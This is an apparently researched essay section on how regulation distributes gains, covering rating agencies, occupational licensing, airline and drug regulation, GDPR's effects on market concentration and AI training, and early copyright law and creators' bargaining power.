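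Congress had also considered a system closer to the Gujarat reform, with a public body assigning agencies to rate structured products. The SEC's 2012 study of the idea recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The SEC held one in 2013 but did not create an assignment system. Issuers might have been able to get around such a system by hiring a second agency of their choice to add a more flattering rating.

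SEC staff still find conflicts of interest at rating agencies. The SEC's report on its 2024 examinations (SEC, 2025) describes an analyst at one of the three largest agencies who voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported the case itself and dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action. The SEC can punish such breaches, but the law limits its power over the substance of the ratings.

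Reform did little to weaken the largest credit rating agencies. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 98.8% of ratings in 2007 and 96.5% in 2012, according to Carrier Management. Jim Hamilton's blog (2020) reports that they still had about 95% in the SEC's 2019 figures. Some conflict-of-interest rules are also harder on small agencies. One bars an agency from rating a client that supplies 10% or more of its revenue. Its purpose is sound, because an agency that depends on one client is easy to influence. But a $2 million client would put an agency with $20 million in revenue at the limit, while it would supply only 0.1% of the revenue of an agency with $2 billion. In March 2026 the SEC refused a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, a temporary exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

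It is hard to show that investors gained from the reforms, and the large credit rating agencies kept nearly all of their business. But their market position doesn't come only from regulation. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that John Moody's first bond ratings, published in 1909, moved bond prices although no regulator used them at the time.

### Occupational licences

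An occupational licence is a form of operating licence that people need before they may do a job, whereas an auditor checks a business that is already operating. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) reports a 2008 survey of about 2,500 Americans. About 29% of workers had a government licence, and they earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Government certification, which reserves a job title but lets anyone do the work, made much less difference to pay.

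One would expect that pattern if licences kept competitors out. But the survey compared different people at one time, and licensed workers may have been more skilled in ways it didn't measure. It also can't show whether customers got better work for the higher price.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to answer both questions by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed work more highly, which made up for about 80% of the price increase, so they lost a little overall. Workers lost more, because higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. These estimates depend on a model of how workers choose occupations, and they cover only occupations that some states license and others don't, so they are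 weak evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses.

If that is right, even licence holders often gain little. Those more likely to benefit are people who were already in the trade when the requirement took effect and were exempt from it, and the schools that sell the training.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied customers who hired people for home repairs and improvements through a large website. Customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about whether someone had a licence. Stricter state licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with happier customers. However, customers may be satisfied with work that has hidden dangers, such as unsafe wiring, which their reviews would miss.

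### Midwives and maternal deaths

Deaths are a better measure when the danger is hidden. In 1900 midwives attended about half of American births. Many had little formal training, and mothers often died of infections that a careful attendant could have prevented. Over the next four decades, many states and cities began requiring midwives to get a licence, often after they had trained or passed an examination.

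*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) collected midwife licensing laws and compared maternal deaths before and after them with deaths in places that didn't change their rules at the same time. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by about 7%. For much of the period, 600 to 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 births, so this would mean 40 to 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. The evidence on infant deaths was weaker.

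The laws applied only to midwives, so the effect on births attended by midwives was presumably larger than 7%. The main doubt is whether places that licensed midwives were also improving public health in other ways. States adopted the laws at different times, so a national improvement in medicine is unlikely to explain the effect, but local reforms made at the same time as the laws might.

Maternal deaths fell, so the midwifery laws pass the first test. There is less evidence on the second, because a fall in deaths can't show how fees or incomes changed. Many doctors wanted to drive midwives out of childbirth altogether, so they may have welcomed the laws because they stood to gain patients. This is a good example of Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", in which people with moral reasons for a rule and people who stand to profit from it both support it.

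### Airline fares and entry

The Civil Aeronautics Board issued licences for a different purpose. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and approved none of them.

Airlines that flew within only one state were outside federal control, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. According to evidence at Senate hearings in 1975, the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while a federally controlled flight of almost the same length, from Chicago to Minneapolis, cost about $39. California's good weather and many passengers may have accounted for some of the difference, but low fares within Texas suggested that they weren't the whole explanation.

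Congress ended most controls on airline entry and fares with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. In *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation*, Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston (1986) estimated that if the deregulated system had already been in place in 1977, travellers would have gained about $6 billion a year from lower fares and more convenient flights, and airlines would have earned about $2.5 billion more.

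The airline rules seem to have hurt the industry they protected. Airlines that couldn't compete on price competed by adding flights, and in the early 1970s their planes were little more than half full. The cost of flying empty seats used up much of the revenue from high fares. Passengers on quiet routes probably gained from the old system, as did some airline employees, but travellers as a whole would have been better off without it.

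The estimate depends on a calculation of what would have happened without deregulation, and fares were already falling before 1978 as jets replaced older aircraft. Competition was also weaker than some reformers had hoped, since an airline that dominates an airport can charge more there. But the Federal Aviation Administration kept its separate power to license pilots and aircraft for safety, and flying continued to get safer.

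### Proof that a drug works

American drug law is harder to judge, because strict rules may save some patients and deprive others of treatment. A 1938 law required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress also required proof that a drug worked. Thalidomide is a weak argument for the new requirement, because an American official had kept it off the market under the 1938 law.

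Companies introduced more than 40 new chemical compounds a year in the decade before the 1962 law, and fewer than 20 a year in the rest of the 1960s. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between demand for medicines and new drugs to predict how many would have arrived without the law, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. He also compared how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them, and concluded that few ineffective drugs had reached patients before 1962. He estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

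Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins replied to Peltzman in 1975 that sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works, because doctors may keep prescribing a useless drug when patients often recover anyway. A government review of about 3,400 medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 supports their argument, since it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients rather than the new compounds Peltzman counted, so the review doesn't directly refute his estimate, but it gives reason to doubt his confidence in the market of that period.

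A comparison with Britain, where the rules were looser, raises a second doubt. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the 1962 law was evidently making new drugs harder to find, though the larger American fall suggests that the law made matters worse.

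Whether patients gained overall is still uncertain. Peltzman's study compares the 1962 law with the earlier safety law, so it can't show that patients would be better off with no drug regulation at all. The evidence on which companies did best is clearer. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that the stricter rules severely reduced small companies' output of new drugs. The largest companies had a compliance-cost advantage. They suffered less, and the weaker competition helped their sales.

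### Conditions for success

Certificates and codes of conduct weren't enough to keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Reports improved when a plant could no longer choose its auditor and somebody repeated the measurements. Such checks are harder in some fields than in others. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again two weeks later, but it may take years to learn whether a bond rating was right, and a single default doesn't show that the rating was careless.

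The kinds of mistakes that auditors are penalized for also matter. Gujarat's bonuses rewarded readings close to the engineers' results. Dodd-Frank penalized rating agencies only for ratings that were too optimistic, and they seem to have responded by issuing more pessimistic ratings. Even an accurate report protects nobody unless the regulator acts on it. In Gujarat, only the plants that faced severe penalties reduced their pollution much. India's state pollution boards had 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant in early 2025, according to Mongabay India.

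The case for licensing is strongest where customers can't see a serious danger for themselves and the licence tests for the skill that prevents it. Midwifery met both conditions, but home repair often doesn't, because customers can judge much of the work and read reviews of the rest. The case is also stronger if anyone who passes the test can enter the trade. The Civil Aeronautics Board instead considered whether the market needed another airline, and existing airlines had every reason to say it didn't.

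Regulators approve drugs based on qualities patients can't judge, and any company may apply, but the testing is so expensive that it keeps out some companies and some useful drugs. A regulator can reduce companies' costs by requiring less proof where a mistake would do little harm, or by paying for some of the testing itself.

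## Studies of European data protection law and market concentration

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including the ID numbers that websites store in people's browsers. People can ask an organisation to give them a copy of their data, correct it or, in some circumstances, delete it. They can also take their data to a competing service and object to some uses of it.

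An organisation needs a legal reason to use personal data. One is the person's consent. Another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", which allow it to use data without consent if those interests outweigh the person's. The organisation must also state its purpose in advance, collect no more data than that purpose requires, keep the data secure, and have records showing that it meets these requirements. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

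Large companies can bear the cost of complying with these duties more easily than small ones. They may also gain because the law makes sharing data with other companies riskier than using it in-house. Suppose a newspaper wants to sell advertising on its website, count its readers and show videos. If it hires three small suppliers, all three receive readers' data, and the newspaper may share the blame if any of them breaks the law. It could instead get all three services from Google, which can better afford a court case. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2024), in *Digital privacy and the law*, quote the economist Christian Peukert and colleagues, who argued that the law favours large suppliers for both reasons.

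Companies that already have customers also find it easier to get consent. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes a well-known company that asked its customers again for permission to use their data. The share who agreed to at least some collection rose from 57% to 72%. But only 4.7% would share their location, and only 3.5% would let the company pass their data to others. A start-up that depends on other companies' data would do badly if so few people let their data be passed on.

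### Website suppliers after May 2018

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured whether websites turned to large vendors. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site contacted for services such as advertising and visitor counts.

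One week after the law took effect, the average site used about 12.5 vendors, down from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so other causes are unlikely.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500. If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the score rises to 2,800. For all website vendors together, the index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Both scores are very low, partly because the calculation counts companies selling quite different services as competitors. The table therefore also shows some categories separately, all compared with the period before the law.

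| | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Concentration, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | +4.9% | +123.6% | +56.5% |

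Google and Facebook accounted for all of the first week's rise in the index, which would have fallen by 6% without them. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Google still lost business in this market. Its share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, but the total number of links fell. These figures imply that the average site had about 5% fewer links to Google and about 19% fewer to vendors other than Google and Facebook. Google gained only relative to its competitors, and the study has no data on prices or profits to show whether this made it richer.

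Fear of liability seems to explain the rise in concentration better than economists' prediction that large companies would benefit because people consent more readily to companies they know. Concentration rose by the same 25 points on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that didn't, so the websites' own choices were probably responsible. It rose by 19% among vendors likely to use personal data and by only 6% among the rest. Sites with a small share of European visitors also cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so these sites risked as much as the others for much less European business.

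By the end of 2018, both vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The rebound is harder to interpret than the drop, because vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year and the average site might have had about 15 vendors by then without the law. Regulators also didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have cut vendors in the first weeks because they expected enforcement, then added them back as they came to doubt it. If so, strict enforcement might have made the increase in concentration last.

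Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market became more concentrated. Google's share rose while other vendors' shares fell or stayed the same. Their data reflect what a visitor in the United States would encounter, while the other study's data reflect a European visitor's experience, so the two studies support each other. Even sites with no European audience, which the law did not bind, reduced their connections to vendors. The one change that lasted was that sites used fewer third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies recognise a visitor, and more cookies of their own. This is what one would expect if the law discouraged sharing data more than collecting it.

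In the thesis *Reciprocal interplay between personal data protection under the GDPR and market concentration*, Yang (2025) found that the law had the opposite effect on social media, reducing concentration across EU countries and affecting large companies more than small ones. Both results could be right. A website can quickly replace a small advertising vendor with Google, but users can't easily move their friends to another social network, and the largest networks have the most data to bring into compliance.

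### Missing apps

If GDPR mainly hurts newcomers, it should keep some products from ever appearing. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by almost a million, or about a third, during 2018. Around the time the law took effect, 600,000 apps disappeared, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. The number of new apps fell by about half. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

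Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than half a million apps disappeared in March and April 2018, before the law applied. Apple's store had no similar drop.

This is a serious problem for the estimate of apps lost. Janßen and colleagues ruled out other Google policies because of their timing, but they don't seem to have considered this one. They note that apps asking for sensitive information, such as a phone's location, were almost twice as likely to disappear in the next quarter (30% compared with 16%). But Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, so that pattern fits either explanation. Apps made in the EU also didn't disappear unusually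 often. About 42% were gone within a year, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU.

The fall in new apps is more convincing evidence of the law's effect, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's removal of apps can't explain it. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, so the missing apps weren't all worthless. However, the decline began in 2017, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but a shortage of new ideas for apps would have produced much the same decline.

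The same researchers surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven reported withdrawing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven reported deciding not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the loss. It is good evidence that the law led developers to withdraw some apps, but it can't confirm that the law caused a third of all apps to disappear.

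### Investment and the cost of data

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The fall was larger for companies that relied heavily on data (31%) and for those up to three years old (30%). It was steeper in the first six months than in the next six.

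These falls are relative to a comparison group. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the finding is that it grew more slowly than it would have without the law. A boom in American investment could produce the same gap, but that is less likely because a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

American investors seem to have been the most cautious. A follow-up paper by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by Americans fell by about 21%, while those led by Europeans fell by about 13%, a drop that was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more European-led deals, as one would expect if they wanted a partner who understood the new rules. Two of the four researchers received support from the Data Catalyst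 Institute.

Less investment in start-ups could protect incumbents from future competitors. But neither study tracked the incumbents, so it is still an inference that fewer deals increased their market shares.

Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a global cloud-computing provider to estimate how the law affected the cost of data. Two years after it took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than similar American companies, relative to earlier trends. Demirer and colleagues inferred that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%.

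Martin and von Grafenstein reject this estimate, although they agree that the law has harmed innovation. The estimate relies on the assumption that the GDPR made storing data more expensive but not computing with it, whereas the law covers both. The largest drop was in manufacturing, which probably handles less personal data than services or software do. American investment in AI also took off in 2018, which would have increased American companies' use of cloud computing. These objections cast more doubt on the 20% figure than on the gap between European and American companies, which may still be partly due to the law.

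### Why the studies disagree

A natural experiment needs a comparison group that the change in law didn't affect, and the GDPR left few such groups because companies outside Europe adopted its rules for their European customers and often for everyone else. A study will underestimate the law's effect if its comparison group also changed its behaviour, and may overestimate it if something else happened at the same time, such as Google's clear-out.

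Researchers have also concentrated on online advertising, where data is easy to collect and the law's effects are unusually strong, according to *GDPR* (2025), a survey of the economic research by the French data regulator, CNIL. The survey cites a study of technology companies across the EU, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, which found that profits fell by only 2.1% and sales did not fall.

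German surveys suggest that heavy compliance costs and weak enforcement can exist in the same country, although CNIL argues that critics can't complain of both because only one can be true. Six years after the law took effect, nearly 80% of companies told the digital trade association BitKom that they hadn't fully implemented it, and about 80% said it had added to their burdens. A careful company can spend heavily on lawyers while a competitor ignores the law, and weak enforcement makes this unfairness worse. Both sources have an interest in the question, since CNIL enforces the law and BitKom's members must obey it.

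Garrett Johnson's survey of the research, quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, found that most studies, though not all, report some harm to companies. He also found "some objective privacy improvements".

### What people gained

The clearest improvement is a fall in tracking. Research reviewed by Martin and von Grafenstein found that European news sites placed an average of about 87 third-party cookies in a European visitor's browser just before the law took effect. The number dropped to about 32 and then rose to about 58, a third lower than before the law. Other studies found smaller falls or none, and one found almost no change in the number of trackers inside apps. People can also refuse tracking altogether, and estimates of the share who do range from about 5% to 15%.

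*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, 2023) examines how some people's decision to opt out of tracking affects everyone else. It uses data from a company that tracked visitors to many online travel sites. After the law took effect, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers.

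Suppose 100 people visit a travel site. Ninety accept cookies. The other ten delete theirs every week, so over a month each looks like four different people. The company sees 130 visitors, 40 of them with almost no history. If the ten opt out of tracking instead, the company sees only 90 visitors, but it has a full month's history for each and can predict their behaviour better. The ten gain privacy, but advertisers now understand the other 90 better, even though those 90 did nothing.

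The value of data protection to individuals is much harder to estimate. Jeffrey Prince and Scott Wallsten asked people in several countries how much money they would want for sharing their data. Chomanski and Lauwaert report that the average answer was $8.50 a month for their bank balance, $4 for their browsing history and $2 for their location. A British study that CNIL cites valued greater control over personal data at £1.1 billion a year, or about £20 per adult. As with Stigler's oil quotas, the amounts are small for each person but large in total.

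These prices may be too low. Few people can predict what a company could work out from their browsing history five years from now, and people won't charge for a risk they don't know about. One person's data can also reveal things about relatives or friends, who have no say in the price. An estimate that counts what users lost in apps but not what they gained in privacy therefore can't show whether the law left them better off.

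Regulators have also imposed their largest penalties on large platforms. By April 2022 they had issued 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, according to Janßen and colleagues, including €225 million for WhatsApp. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Under older cookie rules that rely on the GDPR's definition of consent, CNIL has fined Google €100 million and later €150 million, and the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000. The €150 million fine was less than 0.1% of Google's revenue in the previous year. Fines go to public treasuries, so users benefit only if companies behave better afterwards.

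### Whether the law answers to citizens or companies

The philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that companies have captured a substantial part of the GDPR. They begin with Alexander Guerrero's theory that politicians have little reason to follow voters' wishes on subjects too complicated for voters to monitor, and Pepper Culpepper's theory that business usually wins on issues most voters don't care about. Digital privacy seems to meet both conditions. Few people read privacy policies or understand what happens to their data, and people ask for little money in exchange for it. In a 2021 survey of EU citizens, only 1% chose digital policy as the European Parliament's top priority.

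Chomanski and Lauwaert then look for signs of capture using criteria from the political scientist Barry Mitnick. These require that the industry control the decisions and that a public institution give it substantial, long-term benefits as part of a stable relationship with government. They point to heavy lobbying by technology companies and to the studies of concentration and missing apps. They accept that they have no definitive proof, and that it is less clear whether the benefits are substantial or long-term.

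Their evidence of benefits is weaker than it looks. The overall rise in concentration among website vendors had faded by the end of 2018, which counts against a long-term benefit, and the study of missing apps has the problems described above. More importantly, fear of liability would push websites toward Google even if Google had lobbied against the whole law.

Some of the lobbying evidence also dates from after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The spending figures, such as Google's €5.75 million a year, come from a 2021 report. The most relevant research is Jockum Hildén's study of the negotiations, which compared drafts of the law with what each side had asked for. Hildén found that business groups and privacy campaigners had both been quite successful. Campaigners had less access, but lawmakers took much of their advice. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance also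 helped them by making privacy a prominent issue during the negotiations. Chomanski and Lauwaert rightly treat this as support for Culpepper's theory, but it also means that the public was paying unusual attention to this law, so the theory gives less reason to expect that companies captured it.

Chomanski and Lauwaert's two premises are also in some tension. If people know too little about data to judge a privacy law, the low prices they put on their data are poor evidence that they don't care about privacy. Their claim that campaigners may not speak for the average citizen is more convincing, because people who spend their careers on privacy probably value it more than most and would accept more inconvenience to protect it.

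The behaviour of large companies since then is ambiguous evidence of whether the GDPR protects them from competition. Amazon sponsored a 2025 study by Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025). The study found the law had reduced small companies' profits and discouraged investment. Amazon now uses it to argue for reform, including simpler procedures for small companies. A company that saw the GDPR as a barrier to competitors would have little reason to do this. But Amazon earns money from small businesses that use its marketplace and cloud services, and it might prefer a looser law even if the present one hurts its competitors more.

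On this evidence, the GDPR gave large companies a relative advantage in some markets, at least for a time. The evidence that those companies arranged this advantage is much weaker.

### Businesses and groups between the law and its users

The law created a market for software that shows consent banners, records people's choices and keeps track of data. Among the sites that Johnson and colleagues followed, use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a very low level. Larger suppliers soon emerged, and the market became much more concentrated. Martin and von Grafenstein report that American companies dominate the industry.

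A website pays for its consent banner and usually wants visitors to agree, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired and paid their own auditors. In 2018, most sites that asked for consent offered an easy button to accept and hid the option to refuse on a second screen. Some loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. In 2022, the Belgian regulator fined the advertising trade body IAB Europe €250,000 because its consent system, the industry's main one, broke the GDPR.

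A court case that predates the GDPR made search engines intermediaries. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his home to pay debts. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the page. People can take a refusal to a regulator or a court, but Google's decision is usually the only one.

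In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), Theo Bertram and colleagues, many of them Google employees, counted requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. Just 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests. Many of the most frequent requesters are law firms and reputation-management companies acting for clients. Ordinary people still gain, because they can apply directly and for free. Google gets no fee and has to pay staff to decide the cases, but it has gained power over which true facts about a person are easy to find.

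The GDPR lets individuals authorise non-profit organisations to act on their behalf, which helps because no single user has enough at stake to fight a platform. The best known is noyb, an Austrian group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. It filed complaints against Google and three Meta services on the day the law took effect. More than four and a half years later, in January 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over the way Facebook and Instagram justified personalised advertising. The users received none of the money. They may receive compensation from group lawsuits, but commercial funders often pay for these in exchange for a share of any award, which makes the funders intermediaries too.

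### Consent or pay

Meta changed its legal justification after the Irish decision, and in November 2023 it began asking European users either to agree to personalised advertising or to pay at least €9.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. If Prince and Wallsten's figures are roughly right, most people value their browsing history at less than half that price, so nearly everyone would probably click "agree". The law would then have produced consent that looks valid without much changing how Meta uses data.

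In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that large platforms would in most cases break the GDPR if they let users choose only between paying a fee and consenting to the use of their data for targeted advertising. Meta, which had offered users that choice, cut its price later that year and added a free version with less personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original offer under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law that applies only to the largest platforms. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026.

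A rule that covers only the largest platforms may be a better way to help users without strengthening incumbents. It costs small companies nothing, and it forces a platform to offer a real alternative, whereas the GDPR alone had mainly led to a fee for users who refuse tracking. But many newspapers also ask readers to accept tracking or subscribe, and a general ban on the practice would hurt those that depend on advertising more than it would hurt Meta.

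### Training AI on users' posts

A platform can train an AI model on the posts it already holds, while a start-up has to collect them from elsewhere or buy access. In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults in the EU. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so people who didn't want their posts used would have to object. After noyb complained in 11 countries, Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that legitimate interests could justify AI training in some cases, depending on the safeguards. Meta went ahead in May 2025, days after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop it. LinkedIn followed in November 2025 and also gave users a right to object.

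People can keep their posts out of future training if they know about Meta's plan, find the objection form and object early enough. A post's influence is hard to remove from a model already trained on it. No one is paid for their posts, while Meta gained the use of years of them at almost no extra cost.

There is little direct evidence on whether such rules favour large AI companies. The closest study that Martin and von Grafenstein review concerns California's privacy law, which restricted trade in personal data. Among companies that sell voice assistants and similar products, those with large stores of their own customers' data did better after the law passed. Their customers became more satisfied, their finances improved, and they invested more. California's law is looser than the GDPR, so the European effect might be larger. However, European companies have shifted slightly toward kinds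 of AI that need less data. Their patents for such methods rose by 1.6%, and those for data-intensive methods fell by 1.5%.

Complying with the GDPR can also help companies adopt AI. A study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. Few small companies could afford to reorganise their data on that scale.

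### The EU's simplification proposals

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, as long as people have an unconditional right to object. Coded data would no longer count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The package would also move the rules on cookies into the GDPR. Sites would have to let people refuse cookies with a single click, and could not ask again for six months. The Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree before the package could become law. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged them to reject the new definition of personal data.

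In *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about what to change. Martin wants lawmakers to loosen the restrictions on using data and thinks the proposal moves in the right direction. Von Grafenstein thinks the main problem is uncertainty about what the law already allows, and would concentrate on clearer guidance and faster procedures. If liability and legal doubt push websites toward Google, von Grafenstein's approach could help small suppliers without reducing users' protection.

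The AI clause could help companies of every size, because start-ups also struggle to get consent from millions of strangers. But it would most help the platforms that already hold the most posts. A narrower definition of personal data might do more for small companies, since it would make coded data easier to share.

The proposal would also let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser and require most websites to follow them. This would spare people hundreds of banners and take business from banner suppliers, but it would also give browser makers new influence. Google makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising, so the setting's wording and default would matter a great deal.

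## How copyright and news payment laws divided the money before AI

Data protection law rarely leads to payments to the people it protects, so its benefits are hard to measure. Copyright and news payment laws do lead to payments, and the money can often be traced from the company that pays to the writer, musician or journalist the law was meant to help.

### The Statute of Anne

In 1710 the British Parliament passed the first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the author's rights, the sole right to print it for 14 years. If the author was still alive when that term ended, the right returned to the author for another 14 years.

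London's booksellers, who were also publishers, had campaigned for the law. Until 1695 a censorship statute protected the monopoly of their guild, the Stationers' Company. After the statute lapsed, they repeatedly asked Parliament to restore their control, and they had more success once they began to stress how unauthorised printing harmed authors and their families. They considered their rights permanent, but Parliament gave existing books only 21 more years of protection.

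Most authors sold their copyrights outright for a single payment. Henry Fielding received £600 for *Tom Jones* in 1749, a large sum at the time, and the bookseller Andrew Millar added £100 when the book sold well. Alexander Pope was famous enough to bargain, so he kept the copyright in some poems and sold only the right to print them for a limited time. Authors had also sold manuscripts before 1710, but a buyer would presumably pay more for a book that nobody else could legally print.

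The second 14 years should have helped authors whose books lasted, but booksellers could buy both terms at once. In 1786 an English court held that an author who sold the whole copyright had also sold the second term. In the United States, by contrast, an author who has signed away a copyright since 1978 can usually take it back after about 35 years, and no contract can remove that right in advance. The rule doesn't cover work done for an employer.

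The booksellers also argued that authors had a permanent natural right to their work, and had sold that right to them. In 1769 a London court agreed, in a case about *The Seasons* by James Thomson, who had died in 1748. Thomas Becket and other booksellers then paid £505 for the rights to Thomson's poems and sued Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who sold cheap reprints. In *Donaldson v Becket* (1774), the House of Lords ruled that protection for a published book ended when the statutory term expired. The booksellers asked Parliament for a longer term, but the Lords rejected their bill, and cheap editions of older books multiplied.

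The booksellers lobbied for the statute and took most of the money from it, but they failed to get the permanent monopoly they wanted most. Rights transfer explains the result better than strict capture does. Authors probably gained a little, and after 1774 readers gained a good deal.

### Doctorow and Giblin on "lunch money"

The novelist Cory Doctorow and the law professor Rebecca Giblin argue in *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022) that creators lose the value of new rights because they have to sell to a few large companies. In his 2023 Pluralistic essay *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, Doctorow compares a new right to extra lunch money for a bullied child, because the bullies take all of it however much the child brings to school.

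Doctorow counts five big book publishers, four film studios and three record labels. A creator's pay depends on what the creator could get elsewhere. If every label requires musicians to sign over a new right, the right doesn't improve their alternatives, so it doesn't raise their pay. Doctorow's main example is sampling, the reuse of part of one recording in another. Once musicians needed permission to sample, the three major labels began requiring the musicians they signed to hand over the right to give that permission.

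Doctorow also writes that copyright has expanded for 40 years while creators' share of the profits has fallen. He is right that copyright has expanded. Congress, for example, added 20 years to American copyrights in 1998. But the essay gives no figures for creators' share, and the evidence is mixed. In surveys by the University of Glasgow's CREATe centre, the median income of British authors who spend most of their working time writing fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The surveys can't show that publishers took the difference, because many more people now publish books and compete for readers. In music, Britain's competition regulator found in 2022 that the average royalty rate in major labels' contracts with artists had risen from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021.

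Creators' groups and rights owners reply that even creators with little bargaining power need rights to sell. The lunch-money comparison assumes that the buyer has all the bargaining power. In the invented bargain over a right worth 100, a creator with a fifth of the power keeps 20. Publishers and labels add that they earn their share by paying advances and promoting work that may never sell. In Britain's "Make it Fair" campaign of 2025, newspapers and creative industries argued that AI companies should ask and pay before using creators' work.

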